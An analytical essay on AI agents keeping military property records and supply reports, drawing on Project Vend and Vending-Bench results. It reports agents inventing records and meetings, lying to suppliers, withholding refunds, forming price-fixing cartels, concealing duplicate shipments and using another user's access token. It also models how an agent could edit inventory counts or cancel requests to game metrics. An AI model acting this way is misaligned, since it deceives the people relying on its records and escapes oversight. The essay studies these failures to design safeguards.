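| A false fact | The invented Venmo account | A serial number that matches no radio | The number on the radio itself |
| A false record of an event | The notes on the security meeting | A handover that never took place | The other person named in the record |
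| A false belief about who is acting | The contract signed "in person" | A count that the agent claims to have made itself | A rule that only a named person who was there can report a count |

The security meeting would have been the hardest of these to catch from the files alone. A manager reading the notes a week later would have found a record of a meeting and a fairly sensible explanation for two days of odd messages. Only the security staff could have told the manager that the meeting never happened. Claudius's return to normal is also less reassuring than it looks, because Claudius replaced one false account with another that happened to let it resume work.

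Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered, but found that parts of the setup had misled Claudius. For instance, Anthropic had told it that it was using e-mail when its messages were going through Slack. An agent with false information about its own situation may well find it harder to tell who is who, but that doesn't explain why Claudius said it would wear a blazer.

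This was a single episode with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Anthropic also warned that many agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons. If every battalion used the same model for its property book, the same false entry might appear in many books at once, and comparing one battalion's records with another's would not expose it.

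### Whether later models do the same

Anthropic's account of the second phase, which used newer models, describes no second identity episode, but on some nights Claudius and Seymour Cash sent each other increasingly ecstatic messages. In one exchange they celebrated a rise from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" and listed 27 notes documenting the achievement. The business had shops in only three cities, on two continents. Anthropic eventually curbed these conversations with firmer prompts.

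More ordinary false records have also continued. Andon Labs' vending agents gave customers wrong information about special orders in 2025, and in 2026 Vendo recorded items as procured before it had bought them. None of these agents seems to have made false claims about its clothing. Vendo's mistake is more worrying for a property office than such a claim, because a supervisor will notice a software clerk that says it is wearing a red tie, but the record of a purchase that never happened looks like any other line in the ledger.

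### Who answers for a radio

The Department of Defense defines accountability as an obligation to keep accurate records so that property stays under control. A person or an organisation can accept this obligation, but accepting it doesn't necessarily make anyone liable for a loss, meaning required to pay for it. An AI agent could do much of the record-keeping, but liability requires someone who can pay.

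Under the Department of Defense instruction on equipment, the accountable officer divides a unit's property into areas and appoints a custodian for each one in writing. The custodian normally accepts the property by signing a hand receipt. The instruction defines both roles as held by individuals, and the officer must have suitable training, knowledge and experience. An AI agent could therefore prepare the officer's entries but could not hold the post.

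Inventories test whether the records are true. The instruction sets a minimum accuracy of 98%, and 100% for classified or sensitive property. A unit may test its records by sampling between full inventories, but it must still count everything every three years.

The Army checks more often than that. The U.S. Army's *Command Supply Discipline Program*, a policy memorandum for one post, requires units to verify every item at least once a year and to count sensitive items monthly. Units must also hold a special inventory after a break-in, when an item turns up in the wrong place, or when the records show a negative quantity on hand. A negative quantity means at least one entry is wrong. An agent that monitored the records could spot this at once and ask for a count the same day.

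Another full count takes place when a unit changes commanders. The outgoing and incoming hand receipt holders are supposed to go through everything on the receipt together. The U.S. Army's *What the FLO needs to know*, an article for military lawyers, says handovers rarely meet the ideal, in which all the property is in perfect order and everyone who has signed for part of it is available.

The Department's accounts do not suggest a high standard of record-keeping either, since its auditors could not obtain enough evidence to judge the fiscal 2025 statements. An agent would not have to be perfect to keep better records than people do now. But when people lose track of property, the Army has a procedure for finding out what happened and who was at fault, which relies on the people involved being able to explain their actions.

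### What happens after a loss

During Project Vend's second phase, an employee told Claudius that several people had taken items from its refrigerator without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of knowing who they were. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire, Claudius said that the chief executive would have to approve the appointment anyway. Claudius had only one employee's report that anything was missing, and it could have started by having someone count the items in the refrigerator and comparing the count with its sales and stock records.

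A military unit has to establish the facts before it asks anyone to pay for missing or damaged equipment. The Department of Defense's *Financial Liability for Government Property Lost, Damaged, Destroyed, or Stolen* (2025) sets the current rules. When someone discovers that equipment is missing or damaged, the immediate supervisor makes a general inquiry, whatever its value. A formal investigation must follow if the equipment cost $5,000 or more, or if it is sensitive, classified or leased.

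The investigator uses DD Form 200 to record what happened, how, where and when, who was involved, and any evidence of negligence or misuse. The test for negligence is whether a reasonably prudent person would have acted the same way. The rules give the example of a driver who parks a dump truck on a slope without setting the hand brake. If the truck rolls away and is damaged, the driver's failure to set the brake could be evidence of negligence.

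In harder cases, a senior official appoints a financial liability officer to investigate further. This officer must outrank the people directly involved and have no responsibility for the property. The officer must personally examine the evidence, interview witnesses and, if possible, look at the damaged item. The written findings must explain the loss in the officer's own words, and the rules forbid stock phrases. An agent could fill in the stock number, quantity and price from the records. But if it also drafted the findings, the officer might approve a fluent explanation of a loss that nobody had investigated.

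According to the Army's article for lawyers, the officer looks for four things: responsibility, negligence, proximate cause and loss. Proximate cause means, roughly, that the loss followed directly from the negligence. For example, a sergeant who forgot to lock the storeroom was negligent, but the unlocked door did not cause the loss of a radio that went missing from a truck the day before.

The officer can only recommend a charge. The person concerned may read the findings and respond to them, and a lawyer must review the evidence before the approving authority decides. According to U.S. Army's *Financial Liability Investigations of Property Loss (FLIPL)*, an information sheet from a legal assistance office, soldiers and civilian employees ordinarily pay no more than one month's base pay:

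amount charged = the smaller of the actual loss and one month's base pay

The limit does not apply to some losses, such as personal weapons or damage to government housing, for which a person may have to pay the full amount. For example, a radio that cost $6,000 and should last ten years might disappear after four. If it has no clear market price, the investigator can reduce the purchase price by 40% for age, which gives a loss of $3,600. A negligent sergeant who earns $4,000 a month in base pay would owe the full $3,600, while one who earns $3,000 would owe only one month's base pay, $3,000.

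These cases can take years. *Record of Proceedings* (Army Board for Correction of Military Records, 2025) describes a request for relief from a charge of $1,530.50, which the board considered in August 2025, two years after the investigation began. The evidence included the DD Form 200 from 2023 and the applicant's own memoranda. If an agent had invented a handover in 2023, the false entry could have been among that evidence, and the people involved might no longer have remembered the day clearly enough to contradict it.

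### What an agent's signature would mean

The rules already allow electronic and digital signatures on DD Form 200. For handwritten ones, they recommend keeping a card on file to confirm who the signer is and what the signer may approve. Software could easily produce a signature in an acceptable format, but by signing, an agent would be attesting to first-hand knowledge it doesn't have, as it would with a finished repair. An agent also has no pay to lose. An investigator could ask it what happened, but Claudius answered that kind of question by describing a meeting that never took place, so the explanation would need as much checking as the original entry.

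An agent's entry can still be useful if it states only what the agent's data support. For example, it can record that the loading dock scanner read a radio's serial number, 1127, at 9:14, but it should not record that Sergeant Lee accepted the radio until Lee has signed for it. The property system can enforce this by leaving the radio in the previous holder's name until Lee personally signs. The system should also keep a log of every scan and change, separate from the agent's notes, so that an investigator can compare the two.

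Suppose the system lacks that safeguard, and the agent puts the radio in Lee's name without a signature. The radio disappears, and nobody notices for six months. Lee never accepted it and should not have to pay. The accountable officer is responsible for the records, but it is hard to say whether the officer was negligent, because a reasonably prudent officer might rely on an agent that had made no visible mistakes for a year. The investigation could end with nobody at fault, or with a charge against an officer who had no realistic chance of finding one bad entry among thousands.

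A commander can avoid both outcomes by deciding before the agent starts work which entries the officer must review, and giving the officer time to do so. An investigator then has a clear standard for judging an officer who skips the reviews. If the officer does them properly and the error still gets through, the fault lies with the procedure or the software. The army could also recover some money by making the agent's supplier pay for losses the agent causes, but this would not give the person holding the radio any more reason to lock it up.

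Personal liability gives soldiers a reason to check the serial number before signing for equipment, because an investigator may later ask about the signature. Paying for a loss also does not rule out disciplinary action. But the charge cannot cover the loss of equipment worth far more than a month's pay, and it may make people reluctant to report losses. An agent can also check serial numbers, probably more consistently than a soldier, but only if somebody has scanned the right item.

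### How many wrong records remain

Even a low error rate leaves a unit with more wrong records than one might expect, because errors build up between counts. In this invented example, a unit makes 300 postings a month, and 0.5% of them are wrong. That adds an average of 1.5 wrong records a month. Each month the unit also picks a tenth of its records at random, compares them with the actual property and corrects every error it finds. The number of wrong records grows until the unit corrects as many each month as it adds:

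wrong records that remain = new errors per month ÷ share of errors found per month = 1.5 ÷ 0.10 = 15

The unit has about 11 wrong records after one year and nearly 15 after three. If it holds 1,000 records, about 985 of them (98.5%) are then correct, which is just above the 98% standard. Doubling the error rate to 1% would eventually leave 30 wrong records. Only 97% would then be correct, which is below the standard, even though 99 out of 100 postings would still be correct.

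The figure of 15 comes from choosing records at random, which can miss the same record month after month. If the unit works through its records in a fixed order instead, it reaches every one within ten months, and the total settles at about eight. Older Army instructions describe a similar option, in which a unit counts about 10% of its items each month. But anyone who knows the order also knows which items the unit won't count soon, so a unit might add a few surprise checks.

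So far, the count has been independent of the records. That changes if the agent that makes the postings also enters the count results and can change them. For example, a soldier might report that a radio is missing when the agent's notes contain a handover that never took place. The agent could then decide that the soldier looked on the wrong shelf and change the count from zero to one. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, simply because it trusts its own notes more than the soldier. The table shows how many wrong records the unit would have, depending on how often the agent changes counts in this way.

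| Discrepancies the agent edits away | After 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Half | 14 | 25 | 30 |
| All | 18 | 54 | Keeps growing |

If the agent edits away every discrepancy, every inventory shows perfect accuracy, which an experienced supervisor should find suspicious. Editing away half is harder to detect. In a unit with 1,000 records, if 15 are wrong and the count is honest, the soldiers find and report an average of 1.5 errors a month. If 30 are wrong, they find an average of three a month, but the agent edits away half of them, so the report again shows 1.5. Once the totals have settled, both reports would show 98.5% accuracy, but the true figure in the second case would be 97%, which is below the standard.

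Running the count more often would not solve this, because the agent would edit the extra results as well. The person counting has to enter the result where the agent can read but not change it. It also helps if that person doesn't see the expected quantity beforehand, since someone who expects 12 radios may stop looking carefully at 12. The Department of Defense already separates similar duties among people, and the reason for doing so applies to an agent too. A unit may count a repair or a calibration check as part of an inventory only if the person who handled the item isn't responsible for keeping it.

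When the count and the records disagree, the agent can still help find out why. For example, it may discover that someone entered the same issue twice. In supply stocks, the rules treat that as a posting error, and the unit reverses the extra entry instead of recording a loss. If the search finds no cause, an official may approve an adjustment of up to $50,000 without a full investigation, provided that nobody suspects negligence or abuse and nothing else requires one, such as a missing sensitive item. The agent should not have that authority, because a series of small adjustments could then erase the evidence of its own mistakes. It could, however, add up the adjustments for each type of item and report when they start to look like a pattern. The rules require an investigation of repeated losses once their total value reaches the expected cost of investigating them, and a busy supply office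 could easily miss that point when each loss is only a few dollars.

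## Reporting results: agents that meet the target dishonestly

Claudius gained nothing by inventing a meeting with security. In 2026, agents in Vending-Bench 2 also made false statements, but many of these saved or earned them money. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it, according to Inc., a business magazine. The website Claude World reports that at the end of the simulated year, the agent listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies.

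For anyone who relies on a report, false statements made to reach a target are worse than careless mistakes. Careless mistakes make a unit look better than it is in some reports and worse in others, so they tend to cancel out when reports are added up, whereas the false statements all push the figure the same way.

### Higher scores, with and without lies

Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the Vending-Bench 2 record with an average final balance of $5,478 until Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* (2026). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had almost doubled that. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard in *Vending-Bench 2* with its newer results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table leaves out several models, and each figure averages five or six runs in which the agent had no competitors.

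| Model | Average final balance | Reported lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The top model did not lie, so an agent does not need to lie to do well. Nine models are too few to show whether lying helps on average. The order in the middle of the table also means little, because Opus 5's score on the leaderboard has a margin of $2,094 either way.

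Andon Labs found that the best models use their tools steadily all year and buy at good prices, by bargaining hard or finding better suppliers. There is also plenty of room for honest improvement. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, roughly four times Astra's balance, although that figure does not come from a trial.

Scores from Vending-Bench Arena are not comparable with solo scores, because several agents sell at the same location and each one's income depends on its rivals' prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents Opus 5's $11,182 as the result of competition, but that is its solo score. In the Arena in July, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol had about $7,400 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 about $3,200. In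 September's four Arena games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930.

A newer model does not always score higher. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, ranked 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese video report. The model placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and suspected that its suppliers were part of a test.

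### How conduct changed from model to model

Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them and obtained a 40% price cut, although it had also ordered from competitors, Claude World reports. In the Arena, it organised its rivals into a price-fixing cartel, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that it sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

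Anthropic itself described some of Opus 4.6's behaviour as "overly agentic". In a separate test, the model lacked the credentials for a software task, so it found another user's access token and used it without permission. This is more relevant to military supply than the price of water is, because a clerk who orders parts under someone else's login bypasses the list of people authorised to order them.

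Opus 4.7 behaved much like its predecessor. It invented competing quotes and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested, yet it lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded everyone. It did take part in some price-fixing, though it turned down every such offer in five later games.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8, engaged in less price-fixing than before and no deception, but also earned much less. Most of the lost income had causes other than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine nearly empty. According to a post on X that Backlist lists, Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with a model,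 partly explains the result by the model's weakness against hostile agents.

The reasons Opus 4.8 gave for behaving well are less reassuring than its behaviour. When it turned down a dishonest plan, it usually wrote about possible punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics. In one game, it noted that agents could report each other for unfair behaviour, decided that price coordination was not against the rules, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that led to an action, but if the risk of punishment keeps an agent honest, its conduct will depend on how often someone checks.

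In June, Claude Fable 5 went back to deceiving suppliers, falsely telling one that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It was also the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the firm's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference could be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten even if both models were equally prone to cartels.

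Fable 5 also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does serious harm. A supply office should take this possibility seriously, because a stock count can expose a forged receipt but not a request that an agent has quietly cancelled.

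When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it claimed that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Days later, Andon Labs reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and had broken 11 truces with rival agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Both claims could be true if Anthropic measured deception in other situations. The broken truces may not be the worst of this behaviour, since customers gain when a price-fixing agreement collapses. Refunds are a clearer problem, because Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, TechRepublic reports.

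The pattern had changed again by September, when Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times but kept lying to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked unsuccessfully for a discount to $1.00. It then told another supplier that it already paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied its real purchase prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

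Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. By this rule, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the firm had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods a supplier had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. xAI's Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

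These models are not becoming steadily more honest or less honest with each version, so an army that updated its agent could lose good conduct it had come to rely on, or exchange one kind of dishonesty for another.

### Whether the test made them do it

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 gave the agents an incentive to lie, but they don't explain why some models lied and others didn't. Andon Labs set profit as the main goal and told the agents that only their bank balance at the end of the year counted, so one could object that the agents that lied did what they were asked. A salesperson with the same instructions might also bluff about a competitor's price. But GPT-6 Astra pursued the same goal and made the most money without lying.

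Nobody punished misconduct, either. Agents in the Arena could complain to management, but every complaint received the same automatic reply saying that management might or might not act, and it never did. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. The experiments show how agents behave without supervision, and an active manager might have got better conduct from the same models. A headquarters that collects hundreds of monthly reports and rarely questions one would be more like the Arena's management than like an active manager.

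The hardest objection to answer is that some of the agents knew that nobody they dealt with was real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If an agent believes this, its lie is like a bluff in a card game, and it might not lie to a real person. There is little evidence from real shops, and it is older. In 2025, Andon Labs judged that most of its vending agents' false statements to customers were unintentional, but those agents ran on earlier models.

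But this objection is weaker in logistics than in a shop. A warehouse agent sees stock numbers, unit codes and dates, never the crew waiting for a part. An agent that treats simulated customers as unimportant might treat a line in a database the same way. No experiment has tested this, but it is a risk to check for.

Nearly all the evidence on conduct also comes from one company, Andon Labs, which chose the situations and interpreted the agents' messages. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into a single evaluation. According to the notes to the Latent Space interview, Anthropic gave the findings their own section in the system card for its Mythos Preview model, so it evidently considers the work useful.

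### A fill rate that rises when requests disappear

A supply unit does not report a profit. One common measure of its work is the fill rate:

fill rate = requests filled ÷ requests counted

Suppose a warehouse receives 100 requests in a month and fills 80. Its headquarters wants a fill rate of at least 90%, and an agent has the authority to cancel requests.

| What happens to the 20 unfilled requests | Calculation | Reported fill rate |
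|---|---|---|
| All 20 stay open | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| The warehouse fills 10 of them | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| The agent cancels 12 of them | 80 ÷ 88 | 91% |
| The agent cancels 15 of them | 80 ÷ 85 | 94% |

To reach the target honestly, the warehouse has to find and deliver ten more items. Cancelling 12 requests takes seconds and produces a better figure, but no unit receives anything more. Similarly, when the shop agent doesn't pay a refund, its score improves and the customer bears the loss.

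Cancelling requests can also make the shortage worse, because cancelled requests no longer count as backorders in the warehouse's inventory position. If the warehouse has no alternators on hand and ten on order, and the 15 cancelled requests were for one each, the position was 0 + 10 − 15 = −5 before the cancellations and is 10 after them. If the rule is to reorder when the position falls to 5 or below, the warehouse now orders nothing, even though 15 trucks still need alternators and only ten are coming.

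The units will probably notice and ask again. Their new requests get a new date, so the weeks they have already waited disappear from the record. If the warehouse fills these requests the next month, they count as 15 quick successes. The agent would improve both months' figures by making the units wait longer.

Some cancellations are legitimate, because a unit may have entered a request twice or scrapped the truck that needed the part. If five of the 15 were duplicates, the correct rate would be 80 ÷ 95, or 84%. A headquarters can tell which cancellations are legitimate if only the requesting unit can cancel and the report lists cancelled requests next to the fill rate. The unit's confirmation matters more than the agent's stated reason, because an agent can easily invent a plausible reason.

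Even a true fill rate can hide a bad result. Suppose a warehouse receives 100 requests, 90 for air filters and ten for alternators, and the agent fills only the filter requests. It can truthfully report a 90% fill rate while ten trucks stand idle without alternators. A rule against lying would not prevent this. Headquarters would need to see separate rates for each priority level and how long the oldest requests have been open.

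### Trucks that are ready only on paper

Equipment readiness has the same weakness, and the result may decide whether a commander sends a unit out. A simple version counts the days on which vehicles could do their job:

readiness rate = vehicle-days available ÷ vehicle-days possible

Suppose a company has 20 trucks in a 30-day month, or 600 possible truck-days. Three trucks stand idle all month because each lacks a different part, so the true rate is 510 ÷ 600, or 85%. Suppose an agent records all three as repaired from day 11, when it expects the parts to arrive. That falsely counts 60 truck-days as working and raises the rate to 570 ÷ 600, or 95%. On the last day of the month, the record shows 20 working trucks, and a commander who plans a convoy of 20 will find that three cannot move.

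The company could also reach 95% honestly. On the first day, mechanics could take two parts from the third truck to fix the other two. Nineteen trucks would then run for the whole month, which also gives 570 truck-days. This makes extra work and leaves the third truck missing three parts, but the commander really has 19 trucks. The monthly percentage is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a headquarters has to ask for the trucks' numbers and send someone to start a few of them.

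People produced false reports of this kind long before language models existed. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), a U.S. Army War College study by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, argued that the Army demands more of its officers than they have time to do. Officers then report meeting requirements they haven't met, and many become so used to this that they no longer consider it lying. The study relies largely on conversations with officers, so it is better evidence of how the habit develops than of how common it is.

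An agent in that system would have no promotion to lose by reporting that the unit completed only six of ten required inspections. But if its developers reward it for a high completion rate, it has a similar reason to exaggerate. Old reports are also poor examples for it to copy, because they may describe inspections that nobody carried out. Headquarters can reduce the pressure on both people and agents by accepting "not done" as an answer and dropping requirements that units have no time to meet.

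### Surplus goods, suppliers and rivals

Agents running a military storeroom could easily handle surplus goods as the shop agents did. Suppose a depot mistakenly sends a warehouse the same order of 40 filters twice. If the warehouse's agent conceals the second delivery, as Grok recommended in its notes, the warehouse has a private reserve that protects its fill rate in a bad month. Another warehouse may run out because the depot's records show nothing left to send. The agent that benefits should therefore not be the only one recording what arrives. The depot can compare its shipping records with a scan at the receiving dock.

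False price quotes matter less, since a unit that orders an alternator through the supply system doesn't bargain over its price. They would matter if an agent bought from local businesses, which could lose trust in a government buyer caught inventing quotes. Inside the supply system, an agent might instead invent a history of heavy demand or exaggerate a unit's urgency to get an order filled sooner.

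Price-fixing between rivals does not apply to supply units, because they do not compete to sell to the same customers. Two warehouses that exchange messages about their stock may be doing what the army wants, such as moving spare filters to where units need them. Blocking all contact between agents to prevent collusion would also stop those transfers. The Arena's cartels are more relevant to the companies that sell to the army. If several contractors let agents set their bids, those agents could agree to keep prices high, and the army would overpay like the customers who paid $3 for water.

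## Procedures, supervisors and approvals: which safeguards worked

Claudius's shop lost a lot of money in April and May 2025, but by the end of the year it was making a profit in most weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows no losses from October. Anthropic writes more cautiously that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and half-jokingly concedes that the shop could not yet reliably make money even on its most popular items. Hats with the shop's brand name sold at a loss of about 50%.

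Between the first and second phases, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of agents. It added no new defences against people who try to manipulate a model, so the second phase shows how ordinary business controls can help an agent, but not how well specialised security software would work.

### What Anthropic changed

Most of the new tools addressed a particular mistake from the first phase. The cost display was meant to stop Claudius from selling at a loss, and collecting payment in advance made it harder for a customer to request a tungsten cube and then refuse to buy it. Humans still had to approve every purchase.

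Anthropic counts a new procedure among the changes that helped most. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. Anthropic then prompted it to check both with its research tools first. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic. Anthropic says it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, since a checklist preserves what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. A supply unit would also benefit from such checks. A mechanic who expects a part tomorrow, when it will actually take ten days, may leave a truck in pieces instead of working on another one.

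A prompt is a fairly weak way to enforce a procedure, though, because the agent can still skip it. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' store in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, and someone had to remind it. Software enforces procedures more dependably. For instance, an ordering system could withhold a delivery date from a unit until the agent has attached the supplier's reply.

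Many of the products from Clothius, the merchandise agent, made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks the arrangement worked partly because Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. But Clothius also had its own design tools, and it became much easier to make money on tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine.

All these changes overlapped, so their separate effects are unknown. Anthropic's view that procedures mattered most deserves some weight because it comes from people who watched the shop every day, but they did not test it by changing only the procedures. An army that adopted the procedures without the cost data or the newer model might benefit much less.

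The agents still needed a lot of help from people, who delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers. Anthropic does not report how many hours this help took, so the profit doesn't show whether the shop could have paid for it.

### A supervisor that approved most requests

Anthropic hoped that Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, would push Claudius to perform by setting goals such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. In one message, Seymour required a profit margin of at least 50% and its own approval for all financial decisions. It also calculated that the shop's revenue of $2,649.20 was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, when the correct figure was $12,350.80. The error did no harm, but a supervisor that makes basic arithmetic mistakes is poorly suited to checking another agent's accounts.

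After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Seymour also refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both give up the full price of a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it.

An invented example shows how this can leave a shop worse off. Suppose every item costs the customer $20 and every discount is 25%.

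| Concession | Cost of each | Month before the supervisor | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $5 | 40 ($200) | 8 ($40) |
| Free items | $20 | 4 ($80) | 2 ($40) |
| Refunds | $20 | 5 ($100) | 15 ($300) |
| Store credits | $20 | 5 ($100) | 10 ($200) |
| Total | | $480 | $580 |

The shop gives up $100 more than before, even though discounts have fallen by 80%. If it had started with only one refund and one store credit, the total would have dropped from $320 to $180. Anthropic published the percentages but not the counts, so its figures fit either outcome. The company suspects the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour.

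A high approval rate does not prove that a supervisor is careless, because some requests deserve approval, such as a refund for goods that never arrived. Anthropic does not report the more important figure, which is how many of the approved requests Seymour should have refused. A headquarters should also count every kind of exception together. If it limits and tracks only emergency purchases, units may mark more ordinary requests as urgent.

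Anthropic attributes Seymour's weakness to the underlying model it shared with Claudius, which gave it many of the same blind spots. The forged board papers in the newsroom fooled both agents, which fits that explanation.

### Why the second checker has to be different

Suppose an agent and its supervisor each miss 10% of bad orders. If their mistakes are independent, the supervisor misses a tenth of the bad orders that the agent let through, so only 1% get past both. If they fail on exactly the same orders, 10% get past both, and the supervisor has added nothing but delay. Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical:

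share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share that each one misses and r is the correlation.

For current models, r can be high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Using that value for r in the formula raises the share missed by both checkers from 1% to about 6%. A majority vote of the three models was right in 93.3% of cases, so the two extra models added very little. Three independent judges, each right 92% of the time, would have reached 98%.

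Buying the supervisor from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Google models shared with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found somewhat more shared errors within a company, but accurate models also shared more errors, regardless of which company made them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Upgrading both agents could therefore reduce mistakes but make the supervisor less likely to catch those that remain.

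Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves.

Adding weaker models for variety can reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the models' errors became much less alike, but the group's majority vote was right in only 91.5% of cases, a lower share than for the three best models alone. Even a different type of software may repeat the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model. All these studies tested judgements about text or exam questions, so errors in supply decisions could be more or less correlated.

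A more promising approach is to give the checker different evidence, such as a dock scan or a shelf count. A person who reads only the agent's summary before approving an order is less independent than they appear, because the summary may omit the fact that would have made them refuse.

### Promises made without authority

Claudius and Seymour also agreed to things that no supervisor could properly have approved. The illegal onion contract Seymour proposed was for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the price had risen by January, the shop would have paid the employee the difference, and if it had fallen, the employee would have paid the shop. At $0.80 a pound, the highest wholesale price Seymour had found, the shop would have owed $60.

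The controls on purchases would not have stopped this contract, because the agents only had to agree to it on Slack and no payment was due that day. An agent that cannot spend money can still make promises that other people have to keep or break. The controls would not have stopped the security job at $10 an hour either, and Seymour's approval would not have made that wage legal.

Andon Labs has since given an agent more freedom to spend while keeping the legal obligations itself. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the agent, Luna, received $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna also chose the store's two employees. But SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, and that the company's founders helped with the lease and permits.

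US government rules are much stricter. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the revised text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, only contracting officers may sign contracts for the government. Each needs a written appointment stating any special limits on their authority, and must confirm that funds are available before signing. Defence contracting officers have used this text since February 1, 2026, under the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1*. For larger contracts, an officer normally needs a university degree, two years of contracting experience and the required courses. Agencies can let other people make very small purchases, but only if they are employees or members of the armed forces. An AI agent could draft a contract under these rules, but a human would have to sign it.

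If a government representative makes an agreement without the authority to do so, it is an "unauthorised commitment" and does not bind the government. A senior official can approve it afterwards, which is called ratification, but only if the government received some benefit, the price is fair, a lawyer agrees, and the money was available when the agreement was made and still is. The contract must also have been one that a contracting officer could properly have signed, a condition the onion contract would have failed.

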